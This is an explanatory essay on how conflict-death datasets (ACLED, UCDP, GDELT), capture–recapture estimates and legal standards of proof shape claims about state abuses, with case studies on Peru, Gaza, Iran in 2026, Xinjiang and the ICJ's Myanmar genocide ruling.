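ACLED records events by day. If a report gives 12 deaths over three days of shooting, ACLED enters three events with four deaths each. UCDP can enter one event that spans the three days. The death toll is the same, but a chart of "attacks on civilians" would show three times as many attacks with ACLED data. ACLED also merges different kinds of violence between the same groups if they happen in one place on one day. If soldiers kill ten civilians while fighting rebels in a town, ACLED adds those deaths to the battle's total and mentions the civilians only in a written note.

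The Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone (GDELT) instead uses a computer program to read news articles and record who did what to whom. Högbladh explains that an event in such machine-coded datasets is a single action between two actors, such as an attack, a threat or a retreat, so one incident in UCDP corresponds to several machine-coded events. The March shooting could produce a record of police attacking protesters, another of the opposition accusing the president and a third of a foreign government condemning the police. GDELT may add further records if one article refers to "police" and another to "security forces".

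GDELT's event records contain no death toll. Their number may rise because a crackdown has become more violent or because more journalists are writing about it. The records are useful for quickly spotting that something has happened, but an AI model should not use their number to compare how many people two governments have killed.

Datasets can also define the same label differently. GDELT Cloud sorts protests into three categories with the same names as ACLED's, but its "excessive force against protesters" category requires lethal force by security forces, while ACLED's also includes attacks that cause serious injuries. If police put ten peaceful marchers in hospital and killed none, the march would count as excessive force in ACLED but only as a "protest with intervention" under GDELT Cloud's wording.

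### Recording tolls that conflict

ACLED records one death toll for each event. If reports conflict, it enters the lowest number until a more reliable one becomes available. UCDP records a low, a best and a high estimate. The best estimate follows the source that coders consider most reliable, and if they can't choose between sources, they generally take the lower figure. The low and high estimates cover other reasonable figures. In the villagers' case, ACLED would record 12 deaths, and UCDP would record 12 as both its low and best estimates and 20 as its high estimate. If the villagers then published a list of names that coders trusted, ACLED's figure and UCDP's best estimate could both rise to 20.

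Many reports contain no number at all, and each project has rules for turning words into deaths:

| Word in the report | ACLED | UCDP best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| "Several" or "many" | 3 or 10, depending on the scale and context | 3 |
| "Dozens" | 12 | 24 |
| "Hundreds" | 100 | 200 |

If a journalist writes that troops killed "hundreds", the two datasets will differ by 100 deaths even when their coders agree about the evidence. Both numbers are cautious, since "hundreds" could also mean 700. When asked whether its policies lead to underestimates, ACLED (2020) answered "possibly".

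UCDP's three figures reflect the death counts that coders found and considered reasonable. They have no probability attached, so they don't form a credible interval. *The underreported death toll of wars*, published in 2026, combined a survey of UCDP's coders with statistical modelling and concluded that the project tends to underestimate deaths. The researchers consider their own range more realistic than UCDP's low and high figures. An answer that cites a UCDP range should therefore not state that the true number almost certainly lies inside it.

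Counting how many of the dead were civilians is even harder. ACLED's *FAQs* explain that the dataset doesn't systematically record which side suffered the deaths, because most reports lack that detail. Users often instead add up the deaths in events that targeted civilians. This total leaves out bystanders who die in battles, and it can include attackers, since ACLED counts a suicide bomber among the dead.

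UCDP records deaths in separate columns for each side, for civilians and for people of unknown status. However, it treats imprecise shelling during a war as part of the armed conflict unless it is clear that the attackers targeted civilians. Suppose an air force bombs a city where a few militants live and kills 60 civilians. ACLED would generally treat civilians as the main target if they were the main group affected. UCDP would record the 60 civilian deaths as a result of fighting and leave them out of its figures for one-sided violence. A user who wants to count all the civilians a government's forces killed has to include civilian deaths from both categories.

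### What the two projects say about each other

People connected with either ACLED or UCDP have made some of the main comparisons between the two datasets. Eck (2012), who had co-written an early version of UCDP's codebook on one-sided violence, explained in *In data we trust?* when researchers should use or avoid each dataset. Eck warned that uneven quality control in ACLED could bias studies of violence within countries if researchers did not check the data themselves. That warning is weak evidence about ACLED's accuracy today, because it concerns data from more than a decade ago and ACLED has since expanded from Africa to the whole world.

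ACLED's researchers have compared their dataset favourably with others. In a review of UCDP, GDELT and three more datasets, ACLED (2022) attributes the "drastically different information" about political violence to differences in purpose, coding rules and sources. UCDP's director, Öberg (2025), replied sharply to a later comparison by ACLED's researchers, arguing that it began from the "false premise" that all the datasets try to measure political violence as broadly as ACLED does, and that it contained factual errors about UCDP's rules and sources. Öberg and Yilmaz also responded in a journal article on why the datasets differ.

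Öberg is right that UCDP is designed to count deaths in organised violence, so its omission of a beating or a police killing in custody doesn't show that its coders missed it. But this difference in scope doesn't tell us which project finds more of the killings that both are meant to include. To find out, researchers would need to match the two datasets incident by incident and check both against an independent list, such as hospital or burial records.

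### Three reasons for a gap

Some gaps come entirely from definitions. Nobody disputes that the 11 detainees died, but ACLED counts them and UCDP doesn't. An answer about such a gap doesn't need "may have" or "allegedly", which would suggest doubt about well-documented deaths. It does need to state the counting rule, as in "ACLED recorded 23 deaths in attacks on civilians by state forces; UCDP excludes the 11 who died in custody."

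Datasets also disagree because information is missing. Nobody may know whether soldiers killed 12 villagers or 20, or how many deaths "dozens" refers to. In these cases, an AI's answer should give the range, or "at least 12", and explain who could not investigate. It should also include the date of the data, because ACLED sometimes revises a toll months or years later. Someone who downloads the dataset in March may get a different total from someone who downloads it in October, even if neither made a mistake.

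Coders and programs also make plain errors. A coder may enter one shooting twice because two newspapers spelled the village differently, or a program may read an article about the anniversary of a massacre as news of a new one. An AI model has to correct the resulting number or leave it out rather than hedge. If ACLED had 24 deaths in April because someone entered the same 12 twice, "between 12 and 24 people died" would present the error as uncertainty about the event. ACLED and UCDP both list the sources for each event, so a model with a search tool can often find out whether an error caused the disagreement.

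In practice, a gap between death counts can have more than one cause. Uppsala University reported a sharp increase in one-sided violence in Sudan in 2025, including massacres after the fall of El Fasher. ACLED says its figures for Sudan are lower than some public totals mainly because of its definition, which includes only deaths that political violence directly caused. But it also calls its figures a documented minimum and warns that fighting, limited access and broken communications may have hidden deaths. A total for killings by the Sudanese state also shouldn't include the El Fasher massacres, because the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group that captured the city, are not the government by UCDP's definition.

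### Why averaging two totals is usually wrong

In the imagined crackdown, ACLED records 23 deaths in attacks by state forces on civilians, and UCDP's annual dataset records none. The average, 11.5, doesn't estimate anything, because no definition of state violence produces it. Averaging makes sense when two counts measure the same thing and are about equally likely to be too high or too low, and neither condition holds here.

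If "dozens" means at least 24, the four incidents killed at least 9 + 12 + 11 + 24 = 56 people. The overall totals of 44 and 45 are then both too low, for different reasons. Their closeness doesn't confirm either total, and averaging them wouldn't correct the undercount.

Choosing one definition and then combining the records incident by incident is better than averaging or adding the datasets' totals. Suppose one dataset lists 40 deaths that fit the definition, another lists 50, and 30 deaths appear in both. Together they document 60 deaths. The average is 45, which is lower than the second dataset's total, and the sum is 90, which counts 30 deaths twice.

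Matching records takes care because the datasets can date the same killing differently. If a report of a farmer killed by soldiers gives only the month, January, ACLED enters a date in the middle of the month and UCDP enters the whole month as a range. A program that looks for identical dates would count two deaths. Even after careful matching, the 60 are only the recorded deaths, and estimating the rest requires other methods.

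## Estimating deaths that nobody recorded

Statisticians can estimate how many victims are on no list by measuring how much the existing lists overlap. This method, called multiple systems estimation or capture–recapture, comes from biology, where researchers mark some fish, release them and count how many of the next catch carry a mark.

Suppose a human rights group names 400 people who died in a crackdown, a church names 300, and 120 names are on both lists. The group had therefore found 120 of the church's 300 victims, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all victims, its 400 names are 40% of the total:

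N = 400 × 300 / 120 = 1,000

Together the lists name 400 + 300 − 120 = 580 people, so the estimate implies another 420 deaths that neither recorded.

This works only if both lists cover the same killings, contain only real victims and are matched correctly. If analysts miss 30 of the 120 matches because the lists spell names differently, the estimate rises to 1,333.

The formula also assumes that being on one list doesn't change a victim's chance of being on the other. Suppose the group and the church share a lawyer who sends the same families to both, and 200 names appear on both lists. The formula then gives 400 × 300 / 200 = 600, even though 1,000 people died. If many families instead trust the group and avoid the church, the overlap might be 60 and the estimate 2,000.

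Lists can be dependent even if the people who compile them never meet. For example, two lists might each include 60% of the 500 victims in a city and 10% of the 500 victims in remote villages. Each list then has 350 names, 185 names are on both, and the estimate is 662 victims instead of 1,000, because city victims are easier for everyone to find. Separate calculations for the city and the villages give the right answer, 500 each, so analysts usually divide victims by place, period and, if they can, perpetrator.

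### What a third list adds

A third list lets analysts check whether the first two are dependent. Suppose the shared lawyer example also had a hospital list of 250 victims, with 100 of them on the group's list and 75 on the church's. If the group's and church's lists were independent, about 100 × 75 / 250 = 30 of the hospital's victims would be on both. If 50 are on both, the two lists are clearly dependent, and analysts can correct for it.

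Write n110 for the number of victims on the first two lists but not the third, and so on. The number on no list is then:

n000 = (n111 × n100 × n010 × n001) / (n110 × n101 × n011)

The estimated number of people missing from all three lists is (50 × 150 × 75 × 125) / (150 × 50 × 25) = 375. Another 625 people are on the lists, so the estimated total is again 1,000.

The formula allows any pair of lists to be dependent, but assumes the dependence is equally strong among people on the third list and people not on it. No data can test this assumption, because it partly concerns victims nobody recorded. More lists allow weaker assumptions but also give the analyst more models to choose from, as Daniel Manrique-Vallier, Patrick Ball and a colleague explain in *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict* (2019). If a government kills people in a secret prison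 that no list could cover, the overlaps between lists provide no evidence of those deaths.

### Who killed more people in Peru

From 1980 to 2000, the Peruvian state fought the Maoist guerrillas of Shining Path. Peru's Truth and Reconciliation Commission had data on about 25,000 deaths. Its analysts, some from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), combined this data with five other databases, as HRDAG's *Reality and Risk in Our Mortality Study of the Peruvian TRC* describes. In 2003 the commission estimated that about 69,000 people had died or disappeared, and attributed a little under half of these cases to Shining Path and about 30% to the state.

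The other databases contained few of Shining Path's victims. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021), a later reanalysis, reports that the public defender's office had recorded fewer than 70 and the non-governmental organisations fewer than 400. With so little overlap, the analysts could not estimate Shining Path's killings directly in many places. They estimated the total killed by both perpetrators and subtracted their estimate of the state's killings, as HRDAG's *Peruvian Truth and Reconciliation Commission’s Conflict Mortality Study* explains.

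The economist Silvio Rendon had criticised this method in *A Discrete Choice Approach to Estimating Armed Conflicts’ Casualties* (2012) and did so again in 2019, arguing that combining the perpetrators distorted the result. An invented example with two lists shows how that could happen. Each side has killed 500 people:

| Victims of | Commission's list | Other list | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
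| The state | 100 | 300 | 60 | 500 |
| Shining Path | 250 | 10 | 5 | 500 |
| Both combined | 350 | 310 | 65 | 1,669 |

Subtracting 500 from 1,669 gives 1,169 killings by Shining Path, more than twice the true number. The combined lists overlap too little because each concentrates on a different perpetrator's victims. The commission's analysts merged four of their six lists into one, which left them with three, and could correct for some of this dependence between the lists.

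But the direct method is also sensitive to chance. If three of Shining Path's victims had happened to appear on both lists instead of five, the direct estimate would have been 833, and with eight it would have been about 310.

Rendon made direct estimates where the data allowed and extrapolated to the rest. According to PoliSciData, a site that summarises political science articles, Rendon estimated about 48,000 killings and attributed a much larger share to the state. Rendon's figure for Shining Path was 18,341, compared with the commission's 31,331.

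Manrique-Vallier and Ball, who had both worked on the original study, replied that this estimate for Shining Path was lower than the number of deaths already on record and therefore impossible. They also found a selection bias, because places with enough data for a direct estimate may differ from places without it. They argued that the commission's approach was at least better than Rendon's. Their data included a survey that a Peruvian ministry carried out from 2001 to 2006 (Manrique-Vallier and Ball 2020, *Supplemental Materials to “Reality and risk”*).

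Rendon answered that their new figure for Shining Path, 17,687, was closer to 18,341 than to 31,331, and that subtraction sometimes produced negative numbers of killings. The negative numbers are a weakness. The comparison is less convincing, because if 17,687 is a count of documented deaths, an estimate of 18,341 implies that only 654 deaths went undocumented.

Manrique-Vallier, Ball and their colleague also reanalysed the data with newer models. One model gave an estimate of 58,234 deaths, with an interval from 56,741 to 61,289, and another gave 65,958, with an interval from 61,462 to 75,387. The models use the same data but their intervals don't overlap, so the choice of model adds uncertainty that neither interval shows. In both estimates, Shining Path killed more people than the armed forces.

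The 2021 reanalysis also attributed more killings to Shining Path but more disappearances to the state. Its estimate for unidentified perpetrators was larger than its estimate for either Shining Path or the state. Shining Path therefore probably killed more people than the state did, but the state could have killed more if most of the unidentified killers were soldiers or police. If an AI model presents the commission's split as a count of known victims, readers won't learn that the split relied on subtraction and is disputed.

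### Death estimates for Gaza

In January 2025, Zeina Jamaluddine and colleagues published a capture–recapture study of Gaza in *The Lancet*. They used three lists: hospital records, an online survey by the health ministry, and obituaries on social media. They estimated 64,260 deaths from traumatic injury between October 7, 2023 and June 30, 2024, with a 95% interval from 55,298 to 78,525. The ministry had reported 37,877.

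Michael Spagat and colleagues later used a household survey, which needs no overlapping lists. Interviewers asked 2,000 households what had happened to each member. The researchers estimated about 75,200 violent deaths up to January 5, 2025, with a 95% interval from 63,600 to 86,800.

According to *Fragmented geographies and trauma pathways in the Middle East* (2026), the two studies imply that the ministry missed 41% and 34.7% of the deaths. Obituaries and hospital records may overlap for reasons the model doesn't account for, while surveyors can't interview a household in which everyone died. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, their agreement on a large undercount makes it much more credible. Recent studies cited in *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* found no evidence of systematic over-reporting, although some critics have suggested that the ministry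 inflates its figures for political reasons.

By March 16, 2026, the reported toll was over 72,200. Scaling it up by the earlier undercounts would give 111,000 to 122,000 deaths, but there is no good reason to expect the rate of undercounting to stay the same. The ministry may since have added earlier deaths to its records, and hospitals may have lost the ability to record new ones.

The estimates of war deaths in Gaza include fighters as well as civilians, and the laws of war allow attacks on fighters and some unintended harm to civilians, so a war death is not necessarily an unlawful killing. Whether a particular strike was lawful depends on its target, the harm the attackers expected and the precautions they took, none of which appears in a list of the dead. A model would therefore be wrong to present 64,260 as the number of people Israel unlawfully killed, or to treat the deaths as lawful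 because the estimate doesn't classify them.

### Iran in January 2026

Protests over prices and other economic grievances began in Iran on December 28, 2025 and escalated on January 8 and 9, when security forces killed thousands of people. The government also shut down the internet. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) dates that shutdown to January 8–25 and a second one to March 1–May 26, after war with the United States and Israel had begun.

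On January 21 the government announced 3,117 deaths. It later published 2,986 names and said the other 131 cases involved unidentified bodies or discrepancies in the civil registry, according to NIAC's *Iran Publishes Names of Protest Victims*. Officials blamed terrorists and described most of the dead as security forces or innocent bystanders. Because the government had a motive to minimise the toll, its number is a useful floor for total deaths. Its account of who killed these people needs independent support.

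The official list is also incomplete. Gooya News' *سازمان حقوق بشر ایران فهرست بیش از ۴۲۰۰ کشتهٔ اعتراضات دی‌ماه* (2026) reports that Iran Human Rights, a monitor based in Norway, found at least 47 people named in local authorities' lists or state media but not in the president's list. Ali Rahbar, who is on the president's list, was reportedly under arrest from January 8. Iran Human Rights' *IHRNGO Warns of Protester Death Sentences, Executions and Extrajudicial Killings* reports that the judiciary's news agency had denied that the province's prisons held any such person.

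Two monitors outside Iran have published the main independent counts. On January 14, Iran Human Rights reported at least 3,428 deaths. Its *At Least 3,428 Protesters Killed in Iran; Serious Risk of Protester Executions* (2026) explains that this count, not yet a list of names, relied heavily on Health Ministry sources, who said the authorities had registered 3,379 protesters' deaths in five days. The organisation then stopped its regular updates because it could no longer check deaths fast enough to meet its standard, which normally requires two independent sources. In September it published more than 4,200 names and listed another 324 cases separately because each had only one unofficial source. Of the deaths it could date exactly, 91% occurred on January 8 and 9.

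The US-based Human Rights Activists News Agency (HRANA) reported higher numbers sooner. By January 28 it had confirmed 6,221 deaths and was investigating 17,091 more, according to the UK government's *Country bulletin Iran*. Walden's *'Unprecedented mass killing'* (2026) reports that by February 3 HRANA had confirmed 6,872 deaths and had 11,280 under investigation. On February 24 it published 7,007 names with dates and places of death, according to Ava Today's *HRANA publishes the names of more than seven thousand people killed* (2026).

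Between the first two of those dates, the number of cases under investigation fell by 5,811, while confirmed deaths rose by only 651. Some of the other cases no longer under investigation may have been duplicates or errors, so adding open cases to confirmed ones could badly overstate the toll. HRANA's total also includes people who were not protesters (363 in the January 28 figure), so it is not a count of protesters killed by the state.

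Iran Human Rights' September figure is lower than HRANA's February figure because the two organisations work separately and accept different evidence, so it is not a downward revision of HRANA's count. A model that always uses the most recent number would wrongly treat it as one. The rise from 3,428 to more than 4,200 doesn't mean that killings continued until September, since Iran Human Rights was still identifying people who had died in January.

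### The figures above 30,000

Iran International, an opposition broadcaster, reported at least 12,000 deaths on January 13 and more than 36,500 on January 25. It attributes the second figure to leaked official documents. In *Where Did the 40,000 Iran Protests Death Toll Number Come From?*, Jamshidi (2026) objects that the broadcaster did not say how officials had counted these deaths or whether anyone had checked the figures.

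The other main source is Amir-Mobarez Parasta, an ophthalmologist in Germany, whose estimate rose from 16,500–18,000 on January 18 to 30,000 a week later. A paper under Parasta's name, on a website linked to a party that supports Iran's former royal family, gives 33,130. Jamshidi could not confirm who wrote it. Eight coordinators inside Iran collected death figures from hospital contacts, and the calculation in Parasta (2026), *Updated Working Paper*, is short:

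1. Deaths reported in 16 cities: 25,654.
2. Deaths elsewhere, assumed to equal 30% of Tehran's 8,354: 2,506.
3. An assumption that these figures include only 85% of all deaths: 28,160 / 0.85 = 33,130.

The assumptions add only 7,476 deaths, so the result depends mainly on hospital figures that outsiders can't check. The paper calls its total a conservative lower bound, but the total could easily be too high if those figures are wrong. Hengaw (2026), another monitor, had verified 330 identities in Tehran Province by mid-February. This shows how much of the estimate of 8,354 deaths in Tehran is unconfirmed, but it doesn't refute the estimate, because checking identities is slow and dangerous.

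Two anonymous Health Ministry officials gave *Time* figures of about 30,000. Iran Human Rights' early count of 3,428 also relied on anonymous sources in that ministry, so inside access alone is no reason to believe either number. A doctor who spoke to *The Guardian* put the toll above 30,000, partly by concluding that registered deaths were less than a tenth of the real number. An error in that fraction would greatly change the estimate. If the 3,117 registered deaths were a third of the total, the total would be about 9,400.

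Jamshidi argues that people who wanted to overthrow the government spread the high figures. Their politics and speed justify demanding evidence, but they don't show that the real toll was low. Mahmood Amiry-Moghaddam, the director of Iran Human Rights, called figures above 36,000 "absolutely realistic", although the organisation had confirmed fewer than a tenth of that number. The journalist Mashallah Shamsolvaezin estimated about 3,000 deaths by comparing burials with normal mortality, according to NIAC's *Deeply Conflicting Casualty Figures Continue to Shape the Narrative*. That method misses victims whose burials the authorities hid or never registered.

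The high numbers are cited much more widely than the evidence for them. Jamshidi found them in Wikipedia, Encyclopaedia Britannica and a European Parliament resolution, and President Trump cited 32,000 and later 42,000. Jamshidi considers Iran International and Parasta the two sources most responsible. Human Rights Watch (2026) instead wrote that "thousands" were believed dead and that communications restrictions had concealed the true scale.

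### Minimum, estimate or guess

Death tolls that look alike can mean very different things. A documented minimum counts only recorded deaths. For a statistical estimate, researchers use a stated method to infer the unrecorded deaths from data that others can examine, and they normally report an uncertainty interval. An informed guess comes from people who may know a great deal, but outsiders can't check how they reached the number.

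| Kind | Examples | What can make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Documented minimum | 7,007 names in Iran | Unrecorded deaths make it too low; duplicates and false reports can make it too high |
| Statistical estimate | 69,000 in Peru; 64,260 in Gaza | Dependent lists, bad matches or a poor model can push it either way |
| Informed guess | 33,130 or 36,500 in Iran | Unknown errors in the sources, in either direction |

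Parasta's figure belongs in the last row, even though it was calculated with a formula, because the inputs cannot be checked and the two factors are assumptions. A leaked government count could belong in the first row if independent experts authenticated the documents and could see how officials had counted.

"Between 3,117 and 36,500" is a poor answer to how many people died in Iran. It combines an official count with an unverified claim and makes every number between them look equally likely. A more accurate answer is that HRANA had named 7,007 dead by February 2026, that the true number is probably higher, and that nobody has yet shown whether it exceeds 30,000.

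Parasta's paper ruled out multiple systems estimation in January because there were no independent lists that researchers could link. Long lists of names now exist, but researchers can't simply apply the method's two-list formula to them. Iran International's *Thousands of protest deaths missing from Iran’s official tally* (2026) compared 6,634 deaths the broadcaster had compiled with the government's 2,986 names and found fewer than 100 matches. With 100 matches, the formula gives 6,634 × 2,986 / 100, or about 198,000 deaths, several times more than the highest claims. The broadcaster may have missed matches, and people whose families sent it evidence may have been unlikely to appear on the official list, either of which would inflate the estimate.

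Copying between lists would cause the opposite error. If Iran Human Rights had taken all its names from HRANA's list, the formula would give 7,007 no matter how many people had died. A credible estimate would need several lists, careful matching and a record of where each organisation got each name. Matching by place also needs care, because Hengaw found that just over half of the 330 victims it recorded in Tehran Province came from other provinces. One list might give a victim's home province and another the place of death.

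## Responsibility, legal labels and standards of proof

Even a complete list of the dead would not show whether the state was responsible or how the law would classify the killings. Answers about abuses often merge these questions with the question of what happened.

A state is responsible when its leaders order an abuse. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, it is also responsible when its police or soldiers, acting in their official role, commit an abuse against orders. So a minister may be right that torture by a few rogue officers isn't policy, but the state is still responsible for it. A state can also be responsible for tolerating abuse, since the UN Convention against Torture covers torture by private people if an official consents to or acquiesces in it.

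Failing to investigate alleged abuse is itself a human rights violation. Benedetto Labita said that guards in Pianosa prison had beaten him. In *Labita v. Italy* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the evidence did not prove the beatings, but that Italy had violated the ban on torture and inhuman treatment by failing to investigate his allegations properly. If an AI model writes "the court found that Italy violated the ban on torture", the sentence is accurate, but most readers will conclude that the court confirmed the beatings.

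The legal label can also be certain when the state's responsibility is limited. In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that settles disputes between states, ruled that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica in 1995. It did not find that Serbia had committed the genocide, because the evidence did not show that Serbia had directed or controlled those forces in the massacre. But it did find that Serbia had failed to prevent and punish the genocide. An answer that says only that the court cleared Serbia of genocide omits this second finding.

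### How strong the evidence has to be

A standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before a court or inquiry makes a finding. Most UN inquiries require "reasonable grounds to believe", according to the UN human rights office's guidance, *Commissions of Inquiry and Fact-Finding Missions* (2015). This means investigators need a reliable body of information, consistent with other material, that would lead a reasonable and careful person to believe the event happened. They usually can't compel witnesses or search a barracks, and they can't send anyone to prison, so it makes sense for them to require less proof than a criminal court does.

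The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals, raises its standard as a case proceeds:

| Standard | Who applies it | What a finding leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable grounds to believe | Most UN inquiries | A public report, often with a call for prosecutions |
| Reasonable grounds to believe | ICC judges, before arrest | An arrest warrant |
| Substantial grounds to believe | ICC judges, before trial | A trial |
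| Beyond reasonable doubt | ICC judges, after trial | A conviction |
| Fully conclusive evidence | ICJ judges | A ruling that a state committed genocide |

The last two standards are about equally demanding. The law professor Marko Milanovic writes in *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that they are indistinguishable in practice, and that the ICJ avoided the criminal phrase because it is associated with criminal trials.

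Stephen Wilkinson's study for the Geneva Academy, *Standards of Proof in International Humanitarian and Human Rights Fact-Finding and Inquiry Missions*, places two more standards between reasonable suspicion and proof beyond reasonable doubt. These are the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not, and clear and convincing evidence. An inquiry can also use several standards in one report. In its 1993 report, El Salvador's Truth Commission graded the evidence for its findings as overwhelming, substantial or sufficient, and "sufficient" meant only that more evidence supported the finding than contradicted it.

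None of these bodies attaches a percentage to its standard, but invented percentages show how two of them can reach different results from the same evidence. Suppose "reasonable grounds" means at least 60% likely and "fully conclusive" means at least 95%. If the evidence makes genocide 80% likely, a UN inquiry should find genocide and the ICJ should not. Genocide would still be 80% likely after the court's ruling, so a model that answered "the court found there was no genocide" would be wrong.

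Something similar happened in the ICC's case against Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan. In March 2009 the judges left genocide out of an arrest warrant because they found that genocidal intent was only one of several reasonable conclusions from the prosecutor's evidence. In February 2010 the appeals judges ruled that an arrest warrant didn't require intent to be the only reasonable conclusion, and in July the court issued a second warrant that included genocide.

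How investigators handle evidence affects which standard of proof it can meet. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, which the UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley first published in 2020, sets out how to collect and check online material such as videos and satellite images. Investigators should save the original file, note when and where they found it, and compute a hash, a string of characters that will no longer match the file if anyone alters it. They should then examine who posted it, what technical data it contains, and whether details such as buildings and shadows fit the claimed place and time. A video that passes every check may prove that men in uniform shot a prisoner in a particular street. It usually can't prove who gave the order, and it would be weak evidence for how to classify the killing in law.

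### Xinjiang

From 2017, the Chinese authorities held large numbers of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim people in camps in the north-western region of Xinjiang. The main kinds of evidence can be used to answer different questions.

Leaked documents are the best evidence of state responsibility. The *China Cables*, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, include a manual in which Xinjiang's security leadership tells camp staff to prevent escapes, lock dormitory doors and keep people for at least a year. The *Xinjiang Police Files* of 2022 contain photographs of more than 2,800 detainees. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute used satellite images in 2020 to identify more than 380 suspected detention sites. Such images can confirm that the buildings exist, but they don't show who is inside or how guards treat them.

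Investigators need witnesses for that. The UN human rights office interviewed 40 people for its August 2022 assessment, and 26 of them said they had been detained or had worked in the facilities. About two thirds of the former detainees described treatment that would amount to torture or other ill-treatment. That share can't be applied to all detainees, because people who manage to leave China and agree to talk are not a random sample.

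The office worded its conclusions at different strengths:

| Question | The office's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Did violations occur? | "Serious human rights violations have been committed" |
| Did officials torture detainees? | Allegations of patterns of torture or ill-treatment "are credible" |
| What is the detention in law? | It "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity" |
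| How many people did the state detain? | The office could not confirm a total |

The word "may" applies only to the legal label. The answer "China may have arbitrarily detained Uyghurs" casts doubt on the arbitrary detention itself, which the office did not do. But it would overstate the office's conclusion to write that the UN found China guilty of crimes against humanity. The office is not a court, and such crimes require proof of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians as well as proof of the individual acts.

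China published a 131-page reply with the assessment. It said the office had relied on disinformation from anti-China forces, and that the sites were vocational centres that lawfully countered terrorism and extremism. In August 2018 a Chinese official had told a UN committee that Xinjiang had no re-education centres, but two months later the region changed its rules to authorise training centres for people "influenced by extremism". China later acknowledged that the centres existed, and a government's admission of something it had denied is strong evidence. Whether people could leave and what happened to them inside remained in dispute.

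In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted by 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, not to debate the assessment. The vote reflects how governments aligned and is not evidence about the camps. In November the UN's committee on racial discrimination called on China to release people it was arbitrarily detaining in Xinjiang. In August 2024 the UN human rights office said that many problematic laws and policies were still in place.

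Genocide is a harder label to support in this case. The US government applied it in January 2021, but the UN assessment did not. Much of the argument concerns births. Xinjiang's birth rate fell by about half between 2017 and 2019, and official figures for 2018 show 243 sterilisations per 100,000 people, compared with 32 in China as a whole. These figures are good evidence of coercive birth control, especially alongside testimony, but they don't establish whether officials intended to destroy the Uyghurs as a group, in whole or in part. The Uyghur Tribunal, a private panel in London, said in 2021 that it was sure beyond reasonable doubt that the birth policies amounted to genocide. But it was not a court, despite using a criminal standard of proof, and China took no part in the hearings, so nobody argued its side.

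No international court has tested the claim, and none is likely to soon. China does not accept the ICJ's jurisdiction over disputes under the Genocide Convention and has not joined the ICC. If AI models stated abuses plainly only after a court had ruled, they would favour governments that avoid international courts' jurisdiction.

### The ruling against Myanmar

Genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. Governments rarely write such an intent down, so judges usually infer it from conduct. The ICJ does so only if no other inference is reasonable. Martin (2026), in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)*, points out that public debate often confuses this rule with the standard of proof. The standard determines how sure judges must be, while the rule determines which other explanations they must exclude. Of the killings in the Bosnian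 war, only those at Srebrenica met both requirements. None of the killings at issue in *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015) did. *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (Opinio Juris, 2026) described the requirements as designed to make findings of genocide "institutionally rare".

On November 19, 2026, the ICJ ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, during military operations in northern Rakhine State in 2017. *After Myanmar* (Mann, 2026) notes that the court had never before held a state responsible for committing genocide. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an unofficial guide to the judgment, the judges accepted an estimate that at least 10,000 people died. They also found that about 392 villages were partly or wholly destroyed and that more than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh.

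The judges voted separately on each form of responsibility:

| Did Myanmar... | Ruling | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| commit genocide? | Yes | 9–6 |
| fail to prevent genocide by civilians who joined the attacks? | Yes | 9–6 |
| fail to punish those responsible? | Yes | 11–4 |
| fail to pass the laws the Genocide Convention requires? | Yes | 14–1 |
| directly and publicly incite private persons to commit genocide? | No | 14–1 |

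The Court also found no conclusive proof that Myanmar had imposed measures intended to prevent births, one of the four kinds of genocidal act that The Gambia had alleged.

Much of the evidence came from a UN fact-finding mission, which reported in 2018 that senior generals should be investigated and prosecuted for genocide. Myanmar's lead counsel, Christopher Staker, argued that the mission's reports fell short of the Court's standard, according to CNI Myanmar's *Myanmar argues Gambia's statements do not meet evidentiary standards* (2026). Courthouse News reports that Staker also warned judges not to assume that an NGO's report proves a fact merely because someone cites it for that fact. Both points are reasonable. The Court treated the mission's findings with some caution because the mission used a "reasonable grounds" standard, as EJIL: Talk! explains, but it judged the mission's methods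 rigorous. It gave considerable weight to a second UN body, the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, which collects evidence with the criminal standard of proof in mind.

Myanmar's government called the ruling "unfair", and its spokeswoman, Khine Khine Soe, pointed to the 9–6 vote, according to AsiaOne's *Myanmar dismisses UN court ruling finding country responsible of Rohingya genocide* (2026). But the six dissenting judges had no doubt that Myanmar's forces committed serious human rights violations. They dissented on intent, because they thought forced displacement and collective punishment were each a reasonable explanation for the violations. The Gambia and Myanmar had each appointed one judge for the case, and both judges sided with the government that appointed them, so the Court's permanent judges split 8–5.

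The dissenters' explanation fits some of the conduct well. An army that wants people to leave might burn their villages. It has less reason to kill people who are already leaving, although it might do so to frighten others into following. The International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) lists sexual violence, the targeting of children and the scale of the attacks among the factors relevant to intent. The Court also said that an army can have a military aim and a genocidal one at once. Another motive therefore defeats the inference of genocidal intent only if it could explain the conduct without any intent to destroy the group.

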